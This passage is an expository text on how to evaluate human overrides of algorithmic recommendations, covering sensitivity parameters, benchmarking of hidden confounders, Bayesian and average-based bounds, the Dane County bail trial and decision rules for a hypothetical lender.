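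Even with perfect data, a reviewer can pass the test and still do harm, because the test accepts the reviewer's own view of how bad each error is. Suppose a loan officer who strongly dislikes defaults approves applicants who default 20% of the time, and overrides the algorithm to refuse 400 applicants, 40% of whom would have defaulted. Both decisions are consistent with refusing anyone whose risk of default is above 30%, so the officer passes. But the overrides were right 160 times and wrong 240 times, a net loss of 80 correct decisions for a lender that weighs the two errors equally.

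*Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (Babichenko, 2026) gives an example, restated here for 300 loan applications, in which the log does not show whether the decision-maker or an adviser is better informed. A loan officer and an algorithm agree on refusing 100 applicants and approving another 100, of whom 20 default. The officer refuses the last 100 against the algorithm's advice. If the algorithm is better informed, 20 of those 100 would have defaulted, and the overrides produce 60 fewer correct decisions than following the advice would have. If the officer is better informed, 60 would have defaulted, and the overrides produce 20 more. In both cases, the log is the same and the officer makes the best decision that the officer's own information allows.

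### Mistaken reviewers whose overrides help

Proof of a systematic mistake doesn't settle whether overrides are worthwhile either. A reviewer who fails the test has done worse than they could have, but V can still be positive because it depends on whether they did better than the algorithm, which also makes mistakes.

The imaginary lender can be in both situations at once. We can treat its officers as a single reviewer with the same threshold for everyone. If other evidence shows that b, the number of refused applicants who would have failed, is between 115 and 125, the overrides gain between 10 and 30 correct decisions, because V = 2b − 220. But then at most 125 of the 400 refused applicants, or 31%, would have failed, while 35% of those approved against advice did fail, and no private information can justify that combination.

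If the lender switched overrides off because of this, it would lose those 10 to 30 correct decisions. With equal weights, it would do much better to keep the overrides to approve, which gain 180 correct decisions, and stop the overrides to refuse, which lose 150 to 170.

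## How large a hidden influence is plausible?

Every interval from a sensitivity model depends on a number, here Λ, that the analyst has to supply because the log doesn't contain it. Three lenders with the same log can have different values of Λ. Measured on outcomes, Λ was 2.19 where officers phoned employers and 1.57 where they distrusted newcomers, and it would be 1 if officers refused people at random. *Causal Machine Learning Is Not a Panacea* (Tjandra, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes the absence of unobserved confounding as unverifiable in observational data.

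Evidence from outside the log can rule out some values of Λ. The lenient officer's record implied that at least 121 of the 400 refused applicants would have failed, so Λ had to be at least 1.51. Without such evidence, an analyst has to argue for a value or leave the judgement to the reader.

### Comparing a hidden fact with a recorded one

Analysts often argue by analogy, a practice called benchmarking. They pretend that a recorded feature is missing and measure how much difference it makes:

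1. Estimate each applicant's odds of approval from the full record.
2. Leave out one feature, such as income, and estimate the odds again.
3. For each applicant, divide the larger odds by the smaller. The largest ratio is the benchmark for that feature.
4. Repeat for other features, and compare the benchmarks with the breakdown value.

Suppose the imaginary lender's log shows that 1,000 of the 7,000 applicants recommended for approval were recently late with a payment. Officers refused 10% of these applicants, so their odds of approval were 9 to 1. They refused 5% of the others, whose odds were 19 to 1. If we ignore late payments, everyone's odds are 16.5 to 1. The benchmark is 16.5/9 = 1.83.

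Suppose also that approved applicants with a late payment fail 39% of the time, and those without one fail 17% of the time. An analyst who uses the feature would expect 39 + 51 = 90 of the 400 refused applicants to fail. This changes V from −60 to −40 and lowers the breakdown value from 1.375 to 1.22. At Λ = 1.83, V could be anywhere from −122 to +100, so a hidden fact that sways officers as much as late payments do might reverse the conclusion that overrides do harm.

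But that benchmark covers only the officers' decisions. It allows the hidden fact to predict default far better than late payments do. Including late payments in the estimate raises the estimated failure rate among refused applicants from 20% to 22.5%, a ratio of 1.125. If the hidden fact resembles late payments in this respect too, V lies between −60 and about −18, and the overrides still do harm. The lender's conclusion therefore depends on whether it benchmarks decisions or outcomes. *Automatic debiased machine learning and sensitivity analysis for sample selection models* (2026) separately measures how strongly a recorded feature is linked to selection and to the outcome, and also measures how closely the two effects align.

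*Doubly valid and doubly sharp sensitivity analysis to unobserved confounding* applied the odds benchmark to the heart catheter records described earlier. Most recorded features had a benchmark above the breakdown value, and only nine fell below it. A hidden fact as influential as a typical recorded feature could therefore explain the apparent harm from catheters.

The choice of which features to leave out matters a lot. If the log contains both income and bank balance, leaving out income alone may change little because the balance carries much of the same information. *Calibrated sensitivity models* (McClean, Branson and Kennedy, 2024) recommends considering groups of similar features, and acknowledges that an analyst could choose features that make a finding look robust. *Nonparametric Sensitivity Analysis for Unobserved Confounding with Survival Outcomes* (2025) offers an average across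 sets of features of a given size, which makes it harder to pick a convenient set.

Benchmarks also have sampling error, which analysts often ignore. *A simple sensitivity analysis for observational studies* (2026) considers whether a sibling's death lowers educational attainment or an unrecorded disability explains the link. It uses the effect of having a teenage mother as the benchmark. After allowing for sampling error, the benchmark could be as large as 0.383 and the effect of a sibling's death as small as 0.344, so the comparison is inconclusive.

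McClean and colleagues make the benchmark part of the assumption. The analyst assumes that hidden confounding is at most Γ times a stated measure of recorded confounding, and the confidence interval accounts for the error in that measure. This Γ is different from Rosenbaum's. They show that this approach can make a finding look either more or less robust.

### Why a benchmark can be too low

*Making sense of sensitivity* (Cinelli and Hazlett, 2020) shows that benchmarks can mislead even when the hidden fact is exactly like the recorded one. In its example, reproduced in *The Risks of Informal Benchmarking*, a treatment D has no effect on an outcome Y. Two independent features, X and Z, affect both D and Y with equal strength, but the analyst sees only X. Regressing Y on D and X then gives D an effect of 0.5, all of it due to Z. If the analyst assumes that Z is as strong as X appears to be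 in the data, the estimate falls only to about 0.31, whereas including Z in the regression would reduce it to zero.

Part of the reason is that X explains a third of the variation in D, but Z explains half of what is left. The analyst also measures the link between X and Y among cases with the same D, where a high X tends to go with a low Z, and this hides part of X's effect. Similarly, a loan officer who approves someone with a late payment may have a good reason that isn't in the log, so late payments can look less risky among approved loans than they are.

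*Causal inference and racial bias in policing* (2024) includes a similar simulation in which the usual benchmark was far too low, even though the hidden and recorded features were identical. To correct this, Cinelli and Hazlett assume that the hidden feature's strength is at most some multiple of the recorded feature's, then derive the largest bias this allows. In their example, the corrected bound reaches zero.

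The correction doesn't help if the hidden fact is unlike anything on record, which is a particular problem for overrides. The algorithm has already used the recorded features, so applicants it recommends approving tend to look safe on paper. An officer who refuses one of them often has a reason that isn't on record. In the phone-call example, the warning changed the odds of approval by a factor of about 25, compared with 1.83 for late payments. The corresponding factors for outcomes are 2.19 and 1.125. A lender that used late payments as its benchmark would conclude that its overrides did harm, when they gained 130 correct decisions.

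A recorded fact that officers treat as decisive, such as a failed identity check, would be a better benchmark. But *Identification and Semiparametric Estimation of Conditional Means from Aggregate Data* (2025) notes that no benchmark limits the actual hidden influence unless the analyst assumes that hidden and recorded features are interchangeable in a strong sense. According to *Sensitivity Analysis for Clustered Observational Studies* (2025), an analyst using the marginal sensitivity model must assume that the largest error for any individual is the same whether the hidden fact or the recorded one is left out.

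Many methods that compare hidden and recorded features also assume that the two are uncorrelated. *Assessing Omitted Variable Bias when the Controls are Endogenous* (Diegert, Masten and Poirier, 2022) describes this assumption as often implausible. For instance, bad news about an employer is probably more common among applicants with unstable incomes.

### Reading a breakdown value

An analyst can avoid choosing Λ by reporting the breakdown value and letting readers decide whether a hidden influence that large is believable. Tjandra and colleagues recommend this kind of sensitivity analysis. The method works well if readers can relate the number to something familiar, as they could with Cornfield's calculation about smoking.

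A breakdown value is less useful when readers have nothing to compare it with. *Formal Covariate Benchmarking to Bound Omitted Variable Bias* (2023) argues that breakdown values are of limited use by themselves because nobody observes the hidden fact. This makes the Australian bank's value of 1.69 hard to judge.

Even a large breakdown value may not rule out a plausible hidden influence. *An average-case sensitivity analysis for unmeasured confounding* (Zhang and Zhao, 2022) examines whether eating fish raises mercury in the blood, using US survey data on 234 people who had eaten more than 12 servings of fish or shellfish in a month and 873 who had eaten less. The conclusion that eating fish raises mercury held for Λ up to 8. But leaving out features such as education or income changed the estimated odds of eating that much fish by a factor of more than 8 for at least one person.

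Two studies with the same breakdown value can also deserve different levels of trust. Dalal, Horng and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Measured Covariates in Assessing Sensitivity to Unmeasured Confounding*, constructed two studies whose values, on a scale from 0 to 1, were 0.833 and 0.838. In one of them, the recorded feature predicted the treatment much more closely. This matters if the feature is an imperfect stand-in for the true cause, as income might be for financial security. In their linear model, the remaining bias is

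γ × Var(error in the stand-in) × [β / residual variance of the treatment]

where γ is the true cause's effect on the outcome and β is the stand-in's coefficient in a regression predicting the treatment. The analyst can calculate the part in square brackets from the data. If officers' decisions depend heavily on financial security, adjusting for recorded income can leave a large bias.

Dalal and colleagues found that age, race, education and income predicted more accurately who smoked in the US in 2015–16 than in the early 1970s, and that the link between smoking and poverty had become stronger. Estimates of smoking's effect on lung cancer from the newer data are therefore more sensitive to hidden social differences.

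### Putting probabilities on the hidden influence

A lender might think that a large hidden influence is possible but unlikely. Bayesian sensitivity analysis expresses this belief as a prior, a probability distribution over the unknown influence. Suppose a credit manager guesses that refused applicants default 5 percentage points more often than similar approved ones, and uses a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 points. In the original example, overrides help if the gap is above 7.5 points, so this prior gives a 31% chance that they help. With a central guess of 10 points, the chance would be 69%, and the log doesn't contain the data needed to tell which guess is better.

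In *Bayesian Sensitivity Analysis for Offline Policy Evaluation*, Jung, Shroff and colleagues (2020) applied a more elaborate prior to bail. They wanted to know how many defendants would miss court if an algorithm decided who had to post bail. Their data covered 165,000 non-violent cases from a large US city, in which judges released 69% of defendants without bail and 13% of all defendants missed a court date.

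The model gives each defendant a hidden risk, drawn from a bell curve, that raises the chances of the judge demanding bail and of the defendant missing court. The strength of these effects can vary with the defendant's recorded risk, but only gradually. The model split the 10,000 test cases into ten groups of 1,000 defendants with similar recorded risk. More groups would let the hidden influence vary more freely, which usually widens the intervals.

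To check this setup, Jung and colleagues built artificial data in which they knew every outcome, then hid most of the recorded features. The model used only age in the first test, age and gender in the second, and age, gender and previous missed court dates in the third. The intervals covered the true results in all three tests and narrowed as the model used more features. Intervals from a simpler method, which allowed a hidden fact to double or triple the odds of bail and of missing court, often missed the true results and stayed about the same width however many features the researchers hid.

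With the real data, some algorithmic rules released more defendants than the judges did and still had fewer missed court dates, even after allowing for hidden risk. The uncertainty grew as the rules departed further from the judges' decisions. Results were similar with 5 or 100 groups.

The artificial tests have the same weakness as benchmarking, because they hid only features that the court normally records. The model also assumes that judges demand bail more often from people with a higher hidden risk. At a lender whose officers distrust safe newcomers, a prior like this would have the wrong sign. Jung and colleagues warn that the intervals are less reliable if the assumed form of confounding is unreasonable.

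*Bayesian Sensitivity of Causal Inference Estimators under Evidence-Based Priors* (2026) proposes basing priors on evidence. It contrasts this with worst-case measures, which look for the smallest departure from an assumption that would change the conclusion. For overrides, the evidence would have to be about what reviewers know that isn't in the decision log.

### Limiting the average influence

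A single Λ has to be large enough for the case with the strongest hidden influence, and the worst-case bounds then allow the same influence in every other case, which can be far too pessimistic. *Uncovering Bias Mechanisms in Observational Studies* (Demirel, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of patients with a lump in the thyroid. A family history of thyroid cancer can be critical in deciding whether a young man needs a biopsy, but it matters less for an older woman with past radiation exposure, who already needs one.

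The largest influence also depends on how many cases the analyst has. If each standard deviation of the bell-curve trait described earlier changes the odds of approval by a factor of 1.65, the largest change among 1,000 applicants will be a factor of about 5.5. Among a million applicants, it will be a factor of about 12, even though the effect of each standard deviation is the same.

Huang and Pimentel (2022), in *Variance-based sensitivity analysis for weighting estimators result in more informative bounds*, limit the average influence instead. Their parameter, R², is the share of the variation in the ideal weights that the estimated weights fail to explain. The ideal weights are those an analyst would use if the hidden fact were on record. The largest possible bias is

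√(1 − cor(w, Y)²) × √(R²/(1 − R²)) × √(var(w) × var(Y))

where w is the estimated weight and Y the outcome, both measured in the group that supplies the comparison. The analyst chooses R² and calculates everything else from the data.

Huang and Pimentel used the same fish survey as Zhang and Zhao. People who ate a lot of fish had about four times as much mercury in their blood as comparable people who ate less. The effect remained statistically significant until R² reached 0.57. The benchmark R² values were 0.19 for race, 0.17 for education and 0.14 for income. By the formula, a hidden fact like race could cause at most 42% of the bias that an R² of 0.57 allows.

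For every recorded feature tested, the variance-based interval was narrower than the marginal model's. A hidden fact like education could explain away the whole effect under the marginal model, but no benchmark could do so under the variance-based model. Zhang and Zhao reached a similar result with a different average, which stayed below its breakdown value of 1.9 when they left out education, income and age.

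These models don't always give narrower intervals. When decisions and outcomes are closely linked, Huang and Pimentel's intervals can be wider than the marginal model's, although in their simulations the marginal model's narrower intervals often missed the true value. Their formula also fails if every applicant has the same record, because the estimated weights are then all equal and the calculated bias is zero. Zhang and Zhao point out that Huang and Pimentel's bounds aren't sharp. Zhang and Zhao's own bounds on the average outcome of each action are sharp, but they require a continuous outcome, such as money lost, so they don't cover whether a loan defaults.

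The f-sensitivity models of Jin and colleagues also limit an average, and they can handle yes-or-no outcomes. The limit has to hold separately for every record. The analyst chooses how much weight to give large influences in the average. One option is to average the logarithm of how much more common each person's hidden fact is among refused applicants than among approved ones.

Averaging helps when a strong influence is rare. Among overrides, it may be common. In the phone-call example, 300 of the 400 refused applicants had a warning, which was 24.75 times as common among them as among approved applicants. Having no warning was 0.258 times as common. The average for the refused group is

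0.75 × ln(24.75) + 0.25 × ln(0.258) = 2.07

If all 400 would have failed, compared with 20% of approved applicants, the same measure applied to outcomes would be ln(1/0.2) = 1.61. This is below the limit of 2.07, so the limit rules nothing out, and V could again be anywhere from −220 to +580. The marginal model, with Λ based on the same warning, gave a range of −214 to +554.

Basing the average on outcomes instead gives a range for V of about −201 to +130, still wider than the marginal model's −147 to +130. Averaging would help a lender more if the lender measured money lost and if only a few of its refusals depended on a decisive hidden fact.

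## How wide are the bounds in published evaluations?

The width of an interval for V depends on how many overrides lack an outcome and on how uncertain those outcomes are. For the lender, only the overrides to refuse lack an outcome. Let s be their share of all cases, and let r_high and r_low be the highest and lowest failure rates that the analyst's assumptions allow for them. With equal weights on the two kinds of error, each extra failure among the refused applicants adds two to V, so the width per case is

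2 × s × (r_high − r_low)

The lender's s is 4%, so with no assumption the width is 2s, or 8 correct decisions per 100 cases. If a mistaken refusal counts w times as much as a bad loan, the width becomes (1 + w)s.

Under the marginal sensitivity model, the gap between the two rates depends on Λ and on m, the failure rate among similar approved applicants. The table gives the width of the bounds in correct decisions per 100 overrides that changed an approval to a refusal.

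| m | Λ = 1.2 | Λ = 1.5 | Λ = 2 | Λ = 3 | Λ = 5 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 | 3 | 6 | 11 | 19 | 200 |
| 10% | 7 | 17 | 30 | 53 | 96 | 200 |
| 20% | 15 | 33 | 60 | 107 | 160 | 200 |
| 50% | 33 | 67 | 100 | 133 | 160 | 200 |

Multiplying an entry by s gives the width per 100 cases. When m is below 1/(Λ + 1), the gap is m(Λ − 1/Λ), so it grows in proportion to the failure rate. When m is between 1/(Λ + 1) and Λ/(Λ + 1), the gap stays at 1 − 1/Λ, so the last two rows agree at Λ = 5.

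The intervals in the top row need careful interpretation, because they are narrow as a result of an assumption that almost rules out officers knowing anything important. If similar approved loans fail only 2% of the time, the value of 100 overrides to refuse is between −99 and −80 at Λ = 5. These overrides break even only if half of the refused applicants would have failed, which would require Λ = 25.

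### Width per case and width per override

An interval can also look narrow just because overrides are rare. Suppose reviewers override the algorithm in 20 of 10,000 cases, always to refuse. With no assumptions, V lies between −0.2 and +0.2 correct decisions per 100 cases, even though all 20 overrides could be right or all 20 could be wrong.

Dividing an interval's width by the number of overrides better shows how much an analyst knows about them. The Dane County interval is wider than the lender's per 100 cases (14.8 against 8) but narrower per 100 overrides (60 against 80). The judge overrode the score more often than the lender's officers override their algorithm, but the relevant outcome was missing for only 30% of the judge's overrides, compared with 40% of the officers'.

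The width per case still matters to an organisation deciding whether review is worth its cost, because the organisation pays for every case reviewed.

### Which comparisons gain from cancellation?

Taking the difference between the reviewers and the algorithm before computing the bounds made the lender's interval for correct decisions seven times narrower. Guerdan and colleagues calculate how much this narrows the interval for other measures. The reduction comes from the cases that both the reviewers and the algorithm refuse, here 2,400 applicants, and it is larger when the outcomes of those cases are more uncertain.

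The table shows the results of applying both methods to the lender with no assumption about missing outcomes. Each figure is the reviewers' result minus the algorithm's, in percentage points.

| Measure | Separate bounds, then subtract | Bound the difference directly |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions, as a share of all cases | −26.2 to +29.8 | −2.2 to +5.8 |
| Share of good borrowers approved | −26.6 to +34.6 | −0.2 to +6.9 |
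| Share of refused applicants who would fail (negative predictive value) | −87 to +93 | −7 to +13 |
| Share of approved applicants who repay (positive predictive value) | −2.4 to +3.3 | −2.4 to +3.3 |

Negative predictive value shows how the cancellation works when the two sides refuse different numbers of people. Reviewers refuse 2,800 applicants and the algorithm would refuse 3,000. With b and c again standing for the would-be defaulters among the 400 and the 2,400, the difference is

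(b + c)/2,800 − (210 + c)/3,000

The unknown c appears in both terms and almost cancels, which separate bounds ignore.

Positive predictive value gains nothing because the 2,400 applicants don't enter it. Everyone the reviewers approved has a repayment record, so the reviewers' figure is exactly 78.75%. All the uncertainty is in the algorithm's figure, which includes the 400 applicants whom only the algorithm would approve, so none of it cancels.

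The direct method also makes conclusions more robust. In one simulation by Guerdan and colleagues, the direct interval for a difference in true positive rates excluded zero up to Λ = 2.3, while the interval from separate bounds did so only up to Λ = 1.4.

### A care programme for high-risk patients

Guerdan and colleagues tried the method on about 48,000 records of patients whom a health provider had considered for extra care. Doctors decided whom to enrol after seeing an algorithm's risk score and dealing with the patient. The researchers compared these decisions with a rule that would enrol everyone whose predicted cost was above a cut-off. This comes close to measuring the value of overrides, but the researchers built their own cost model instead of using the score the doctors saw.

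To protect confidentiality, the team that released the data had replaced the real patients with synthetic ones that preserved the averages and correlations. Doctors had enrolled only about 1% of patients, so nearly everyone lacked the outcome under enrolment, and the intervals were uninformative without strong assumptions. Guerdan and colleagues therefore kept all 452 enrolled patients and drew 2,000 of the others at random, which raised the enrolment rate to 18%. They used the marginal sensitivity model with a limit that appears to be Λ = 1.2.

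The direct intervals for negative predictive value excluded zero in every subgroup except White patients under 65. In the other subgroups, the algorithm alone would more often have turned away patients who belonged in the programme. With separate bounds, only the interval for patients aged 65 and over excluded zero. The algorithm alone also had a higher expected loss if missing a sick patient was ten times as bad as enrolling a healthy one.

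These results illustrate the method well but reveal little about the real programme, and Guerdan and colleagues warn against treating them as a conclusive assessment. Even in the smaller sample, 82% of patients had no observed outcome under enrolment, so much of the intervals' precision comes from the limit of 1.2. Under that limit, the outcome rate among patients whom doctors turned away can be at most 1.2 times the rate among enrolled patients with the same record. The real difference could easily be larger, because doctors pick one patient in a hundred, partly from what they learn by talking to them.

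### What the Dane County trial randomised

The Dane County study, which Ben-Michael and colleagues published in *PNAS* in September 2025, covers 1,891 first arrests. In cases chosen at random, the judge saw the Public Safety Assessment, a set of risk scores based on age and criminal history, with its recommendation of release or cash bail. The judge made the final decision in every case, so the study has no group of defendants for whom the algorithm decided alone. Researchers could still calculate the recommendation in cases where the judge didn't see it.

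This design identifies exactly how showing the recommendation changes the judge's error rate. The researchers can count mistaken releases in both groups. They can't count needless cash bail, but random assignment means that the same share of defendants in each group would behave well if released. Each of these defendants either goes free, which is correct, or has to post cash, which is needless. If showing the recommendation lowers the share of correct releases by two percentage points, it must raise the share of needless cash bail by the same amount. This holds only if defendants don't know whether the judge saw the recommendation, since knowing might affect their behaviour.

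Showing the recommendation to the judge did not significantly change their error rate. However, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues report a standard error of 3.6 percentage points in *Supporting Information for Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, which gives a margin of error of about 7 points either way. They calculate that a trial with 2,000 cases would detect a true difference of 5 points only 30% of the time. The recommendation could therefore have improved or worsened the judge's decisions by a meaningful amount without the trial detecting it.

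Every comparison with the algorithm alone can only be bounded, because the algorithm would release some defendants on whom the judge imposed cash bail. These defendants made up 7.4% of cases when the judge saw the recommendation, which gives the width of 14.8 points. They made up 9.4% when the judge didn't see it, which on its own would give 18.9 points.

Randomisation again makes the two groups alike on average, so the outcomes of defendants released in one group also limit what could have happened in the other, just as a lenient officer's loans limit what a strict officer's refused applicants could have done. With both groups combined, the bounds are at most about 15 points wide, whether the analyst compares the algorithm with the judge who saw the recommendation or with the judge who didn't. Using recorded features can narrow them further.

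### Adding sampling error

So far the width reflects only missing outcomes, and an analyst has to add sampling error at each end. Ben-Michael and colleagues follow a 2004 paper by Guido Imbens and Charles Manski, *Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*. If L and U are the estimated lower and upper bounds, the 95% confidence interval runs from

L − 1.64 × SE(L) to U + 1.64 × SE(U)

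where SE is the standard error of each bound. An ordinary 95% interval uses 1.96 because the estimate can miss in either direction. When the bounds are far apart, the true value can't be close to both, so only one end is at real risk of missing it. A 5% chance of error at that end is enough.

In the earlier branch with 100 overrides to approve, 20 of which failed, and 30 overrides to refuse, V was between 30 and 90. The standard error of the measured gain was 8, so the confidence interval ran from 17 to 103. The whole interval is above zero, so the overrides still helped.

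The multiplier of 1.64 is too small if the bounds are close together compared with the sampling error. If they coincide, the interval would contain the true value only 90% of the time, so the multiplier has to rise towards 1.96 as the gap closes. Covering the whole range between the bounds, not just the true value, also requires a larger multiplier.

A group with fewer cases can have narrower bounds if a smaller share of its outcomes is missing. In simulated data, Guerdan and colleagues compared a subgroup containing 8% of the cases with the whole population. The existing policy selected 65% of the subgroup and 50% of the population. Ignoring sampling error, the subgroup had narrower bounds, but the confidence intervals around each bound were wider because the subgroup was small.

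### Did replacing the judge make decisions worse?

The abstract of the *PNAS* paper reports that replacing the judge with an algorithm worsens classification. The detailed results in the October 2024 version by Ben-Michael and colleagues are more mixed. The algorithm alone would have imposed needless cash bail substantially more often than the judge, but the difference in mistaken releases was generally not significant. When both errors counted equally, the algorithm's total error rate was significantly higher than the judge's only when the outcome was new violent crime.

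Violent crime gives a clear answer because it was rare, as a rough calculation shows. About 5% of all defendants in the trial were arrested for a new violent crime. If the 162 defendants whom the judge released against advice offended at that rate, about 8 did so and 154 did not, a net gain of 146 correct decisions. Even if all 70 overrides to impose cash bail were needless, the judge would still be 76 correct decisions ahead. Missed court dates (18%) and new crime of any kind (25%) were more common, and at those rates the judge's minimum lead would shrink to about 34 and 11, respectively. Defendants whom the algorithm flagged were probably riskier than average, so the true leads may be smaller.

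The result also depends on how bad needless cash bail is compared with a mistaken release. For missed court dates, the data favoured the judge working without the score over the algorithm only if needless cash bail was at least 1.63 times as bad. For violent crime, the threshold was 0.35 times. The algorithm was not clearly better at any ratio from 0.01 to 100. The results were similar for the judge who saw the recommendation, which is the comparison that measures the value of overrides.

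Much of the judge's advantage may come from leniency rather than a better ability to tell risky defendants from safe ones. Among cases where the judge saw the recommendation, the algorithm recommended cash bail for 35% of defendants and the judge imposed it on 26%. When few people reoffend, a stricter rule leads to much more needless bail, even if it ranks defendants well by risk. Ben-Michael and colleagues also found that never imposing cash bail did better than the judge deciding without the score once needless bail counted roughly twice as much as a mistaken release. Angelova and colleagues compared judges with an algorithm at equal release rates and found that most judges did worse, so the two studies don't necessarily conflict. An organisation that can change its algorithm's cut-off should check whether doing so would bring the same benefit as the overrides.

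Ben-Michael and colleagues also asked Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, to decide each case from the same inputs as the risk score. It imposed needless cash bail far more often than the judge and had a higher total error rate. Llama 3 is well behind current models, so this result is weak evidence of how a language model would do now. The researchers describe the whole analysis as an illustration because it uses interim data from about 40% of the trial's cases.

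### Predicting the effect of a new model

Trials can take so long that an organisation may have replaced the algorithm before the results arrive. *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues, 2026) uses an old trial to bound the results people would get with a new model. This quantity differs from V because people still make the decisions and only the model changes.

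The main assumption is that the same person does at least as well after a correct prediction as after an incorrect one. If a model in the trial missed a patient's pneumonia and the new model would have caught it, the outcome that similar patients had in the trial is a lower bound on the outcome with the new model. If the trial model was right and the new one would be wrong, the trial outcome is an upper bound.

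Where the models agree, Zhang and colleagues assume that people rely more on a model with a better record on similar cases. Greater reliance helps when the model's prediction is correct and hurts when it's wrong. If neither assumption applies, they set the bounds at the lowest and highest possible outcomes, as Manski did.

The method was tested in simulations based on the Dane County records. Outcomes were scored from 0 to 1, with higher scores for appearing in court and a small deduction if bail was demanded. The table compares the method's intervals with those from an earlier method by Chen and Oberst, which doesn't use the correctness of individual predictions.

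| Simulated setting | Interval | Width | Width with the earlier method | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past trial, same score with a lower alert threshold | 0.430 to 0.761 | 0.331 | 0.704 | 0.726 |
| Past trial, new score | 0.616 to 0.737 | 0.121 | 0.362 | 0.728 |
| No past trial, few alerts | 0.624 to 0.764 | 0.140 | 0.281 | 0.696 |
| No past trial, many alerts | 0.349 to 0.803 | 0.454 | 0.802 | 0.695 |

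The bounds in the first row are wide because the trial model raised an alert for 28% of defendants and the new threshold would raise one for 80%. Most of the alerts under the new threshold therefore had no counterpart in the trial. Further tests showed that the assumption about correct predictions accounted for most of the improvement over the earlier method.

The assumption can fail when people override the model. A doctor who distrusts it might do the opposite of what it suggests, so a correct prediction would lead to a worse decision. The simulations included no one like this, because an alert always made judges more likely to demand bail. Zhang and colleagues offer a check using cases where two models in a trial disagreed and one was right. If outcomes were better on average with the wrong model, the assumption is false. Passing the check doesn't prove the assumption true, because benefits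 to some people can offset harm to others in the average.

The method also requires knowing which prediction was correct for everyone in the trial. A hospital may eventually learn each patient's diagnosis, but the lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. When the researchers hid the answers that would be missing in practice in the third simulation, the interval widened from 0.140 to 0.204 and still contained the true value. They note that this test violated their assumptions, so it doesn't guarantee the same result elsewhere.

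### What made the intervals informative?

The table sets these studies beside three from earlier sections. Their widths aren't directly comparable, because they measure different things.

| Study | What it evaluates | Treatment of missing outcomes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben-Michael and colleagues | Judge against a risk score | Any value | Total error difference at most about 15 points wide; excludes zero for violent crime |
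| Kleinberg and colleagues | Hypothetical algorithm against judges | Worst case allowed by lenient judges' release rates | Missed court dates fall by at least 14% |
| Angelova and colleagues | Judges against the score they saw | Line to the most lenient judge, then any value | 87% to 90% of judges do worse |
| Guerdan and colleagues | Doctors against a cost prediction, synthetic records | Λ apparently 1.2 | Doctors better on negative predictive value in all but one subgroup |
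| Rambachan and colleagues | How well a credit score ranks applicants | Unfunded applicants default 1 to 1.5 times as often | AUC of 0.575 to 0.705 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Judges helped by a new model, simulated | Correct predictions do no harm | 0.12 to 0.45 wide on a scale from 0 to 1 |

The first three studies in the table reached clear answers because researchers could see most of the outcomes that mattered. The judge's overrides in Dane County were mostly releases. New York's judges had released many of the riskiest defendants, and some judges in the mid-Atlantic city had released almost everyone with a low risk score.

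The finding about violent crime in Dane County holds even if all the judge's overrides to impose cash bail were mistakes. The health-programme and bank intervals depend much more on the assumed limit. The health-programme result could disappear if something doctors learned from talking to patients changed the odds of enrolment by much more than a fifth.

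## How should an organisation act on an interval, and what records would narrow it?

At Λ = 2, the imaginary lender's overrides could be worth anywhere from −140 to +100 correct decisions. At Λ = 3, the range is −167 to +260. The lender still has to decide whether to let officers keep overriding the algorithm. *Local Asymptotics for Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (2026) treats this kind of choice as a problem for decision theory, and traces that approach to work by Manski and by Dehejia between 2000 and 2005.

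Hruza, Morzywołek and colleagues (2025), in *Partial Identification Learning with Categorical Treatments for Individualized Treatment Rules*, describe three rules. An optimist picks the option with the best possible result, and a pessimist picks the one whose worst result is least bad. Under minimax regret, the decision-maker considers how much each option could lose compared with the best choice, and picks the option for which that loss is smallest. Ending overrides makes V zero, so the rules give these answers:

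| Rule | Λ = 2 | Λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Best case of V | Keep overrides | Keep overrides |
| Worst case of V | End overrides | End overrides |
| Minimax regret | End them (regret of at most 100, against 140 for keeping them) | Keep them (at most 167, against 260 for ending them) |

With two options, a lender using minimax regret keeps overrides if the midpoint of the interval is positive and ends them if it is negative. The midpoint is −20 at Λ = 2 and +47 at Λ = 3. As the lender becomes less sure how much its officers know, it therefore switches from ending overrides to keeping them, at about Λ = 2.32, because the upper end of the interval rises faster than the lower end falls. The rule gives both ends the same weight, even if the lender finds one of them much harder to believe.

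The choice under the worst-case rule depends on which quantity the lender compares. If the lender compares total correct decisions instead of V, excluding the 2,400 applications that both the officers and the algorithm refuse, the choice changes with Λ. At Λ = 2, officers make at least 5,710 correct decisions and the algorithm at least 5,730, so a lender following the rule ends overrides. At Λ = 3, the minimums are 5,697 for officers and 5,650 for the algorithm, so the lender keeps overrides.

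The decision also depends on the organisation's baseline. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that a decision-maker who wants the best worst-case improvement on a baseline should keep that baseline whenever the interval includes zero. Under this rule, at both values of Λ, the organisation would end overrides if its baseline is to follow every recommendation and continue them if its baseline is present practice.

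A lender could also let overrides stand in only some cases, chosen at random. With L and U as the ends of an interval that includes zero, Jin and colleagues find that minimax regret is lowest when the share is

U / (U − L)

At Λ = 2, the share is 100/240, or 42%, and the largest possible regret falls from 100 to 58. At Λ = 3, the share is 61% and the largest possible regret falls from 167 to 102. If the lender also asks officers for their decisions in the remaining cases, it will learn how well the applicants those officers wanted to refuse repay their loans.

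### Overrides to approve and overrides to refuse

The lender can decide separately whether to keep overrides that approve applicants and overrides that refuse them. Overrides to approve added 180 correct decisions, a figure that requires no assumption about missing outcomes. Overrides to refuse changed the number of correct decisions by 2b − 400, which lies between −320 and −80 at Λ = 2 and between −347 and +80 at Λ = 3.

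Refusing the 400 applicants by override helps only if more than 200 of them would have failed. Similar approved applicants fail 20% of the time, so a rate above 50% is possible only if Λ is above 2.5. Even then, these overrides may not help. At every finite Λ, the midpoint of the possible failure rates is below 50%, so minimax regret favours ending these overrides.

This changes the advice even for the lender whose officers phone employers. Its overrides gained 130 correct decisions overall, but the overrides to refuse lost 50, because only 175 of the 400 refused applicants would have failed. The lender would have done better to keep only the overrides to approve.

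That conclusion depends on treating both errors as equally bad. If a mistaken refusal is w times as bad as a failed loan, the break-even failure rate is w/(1 + w), as before. The table shows the effect of giving failed loans more weight.

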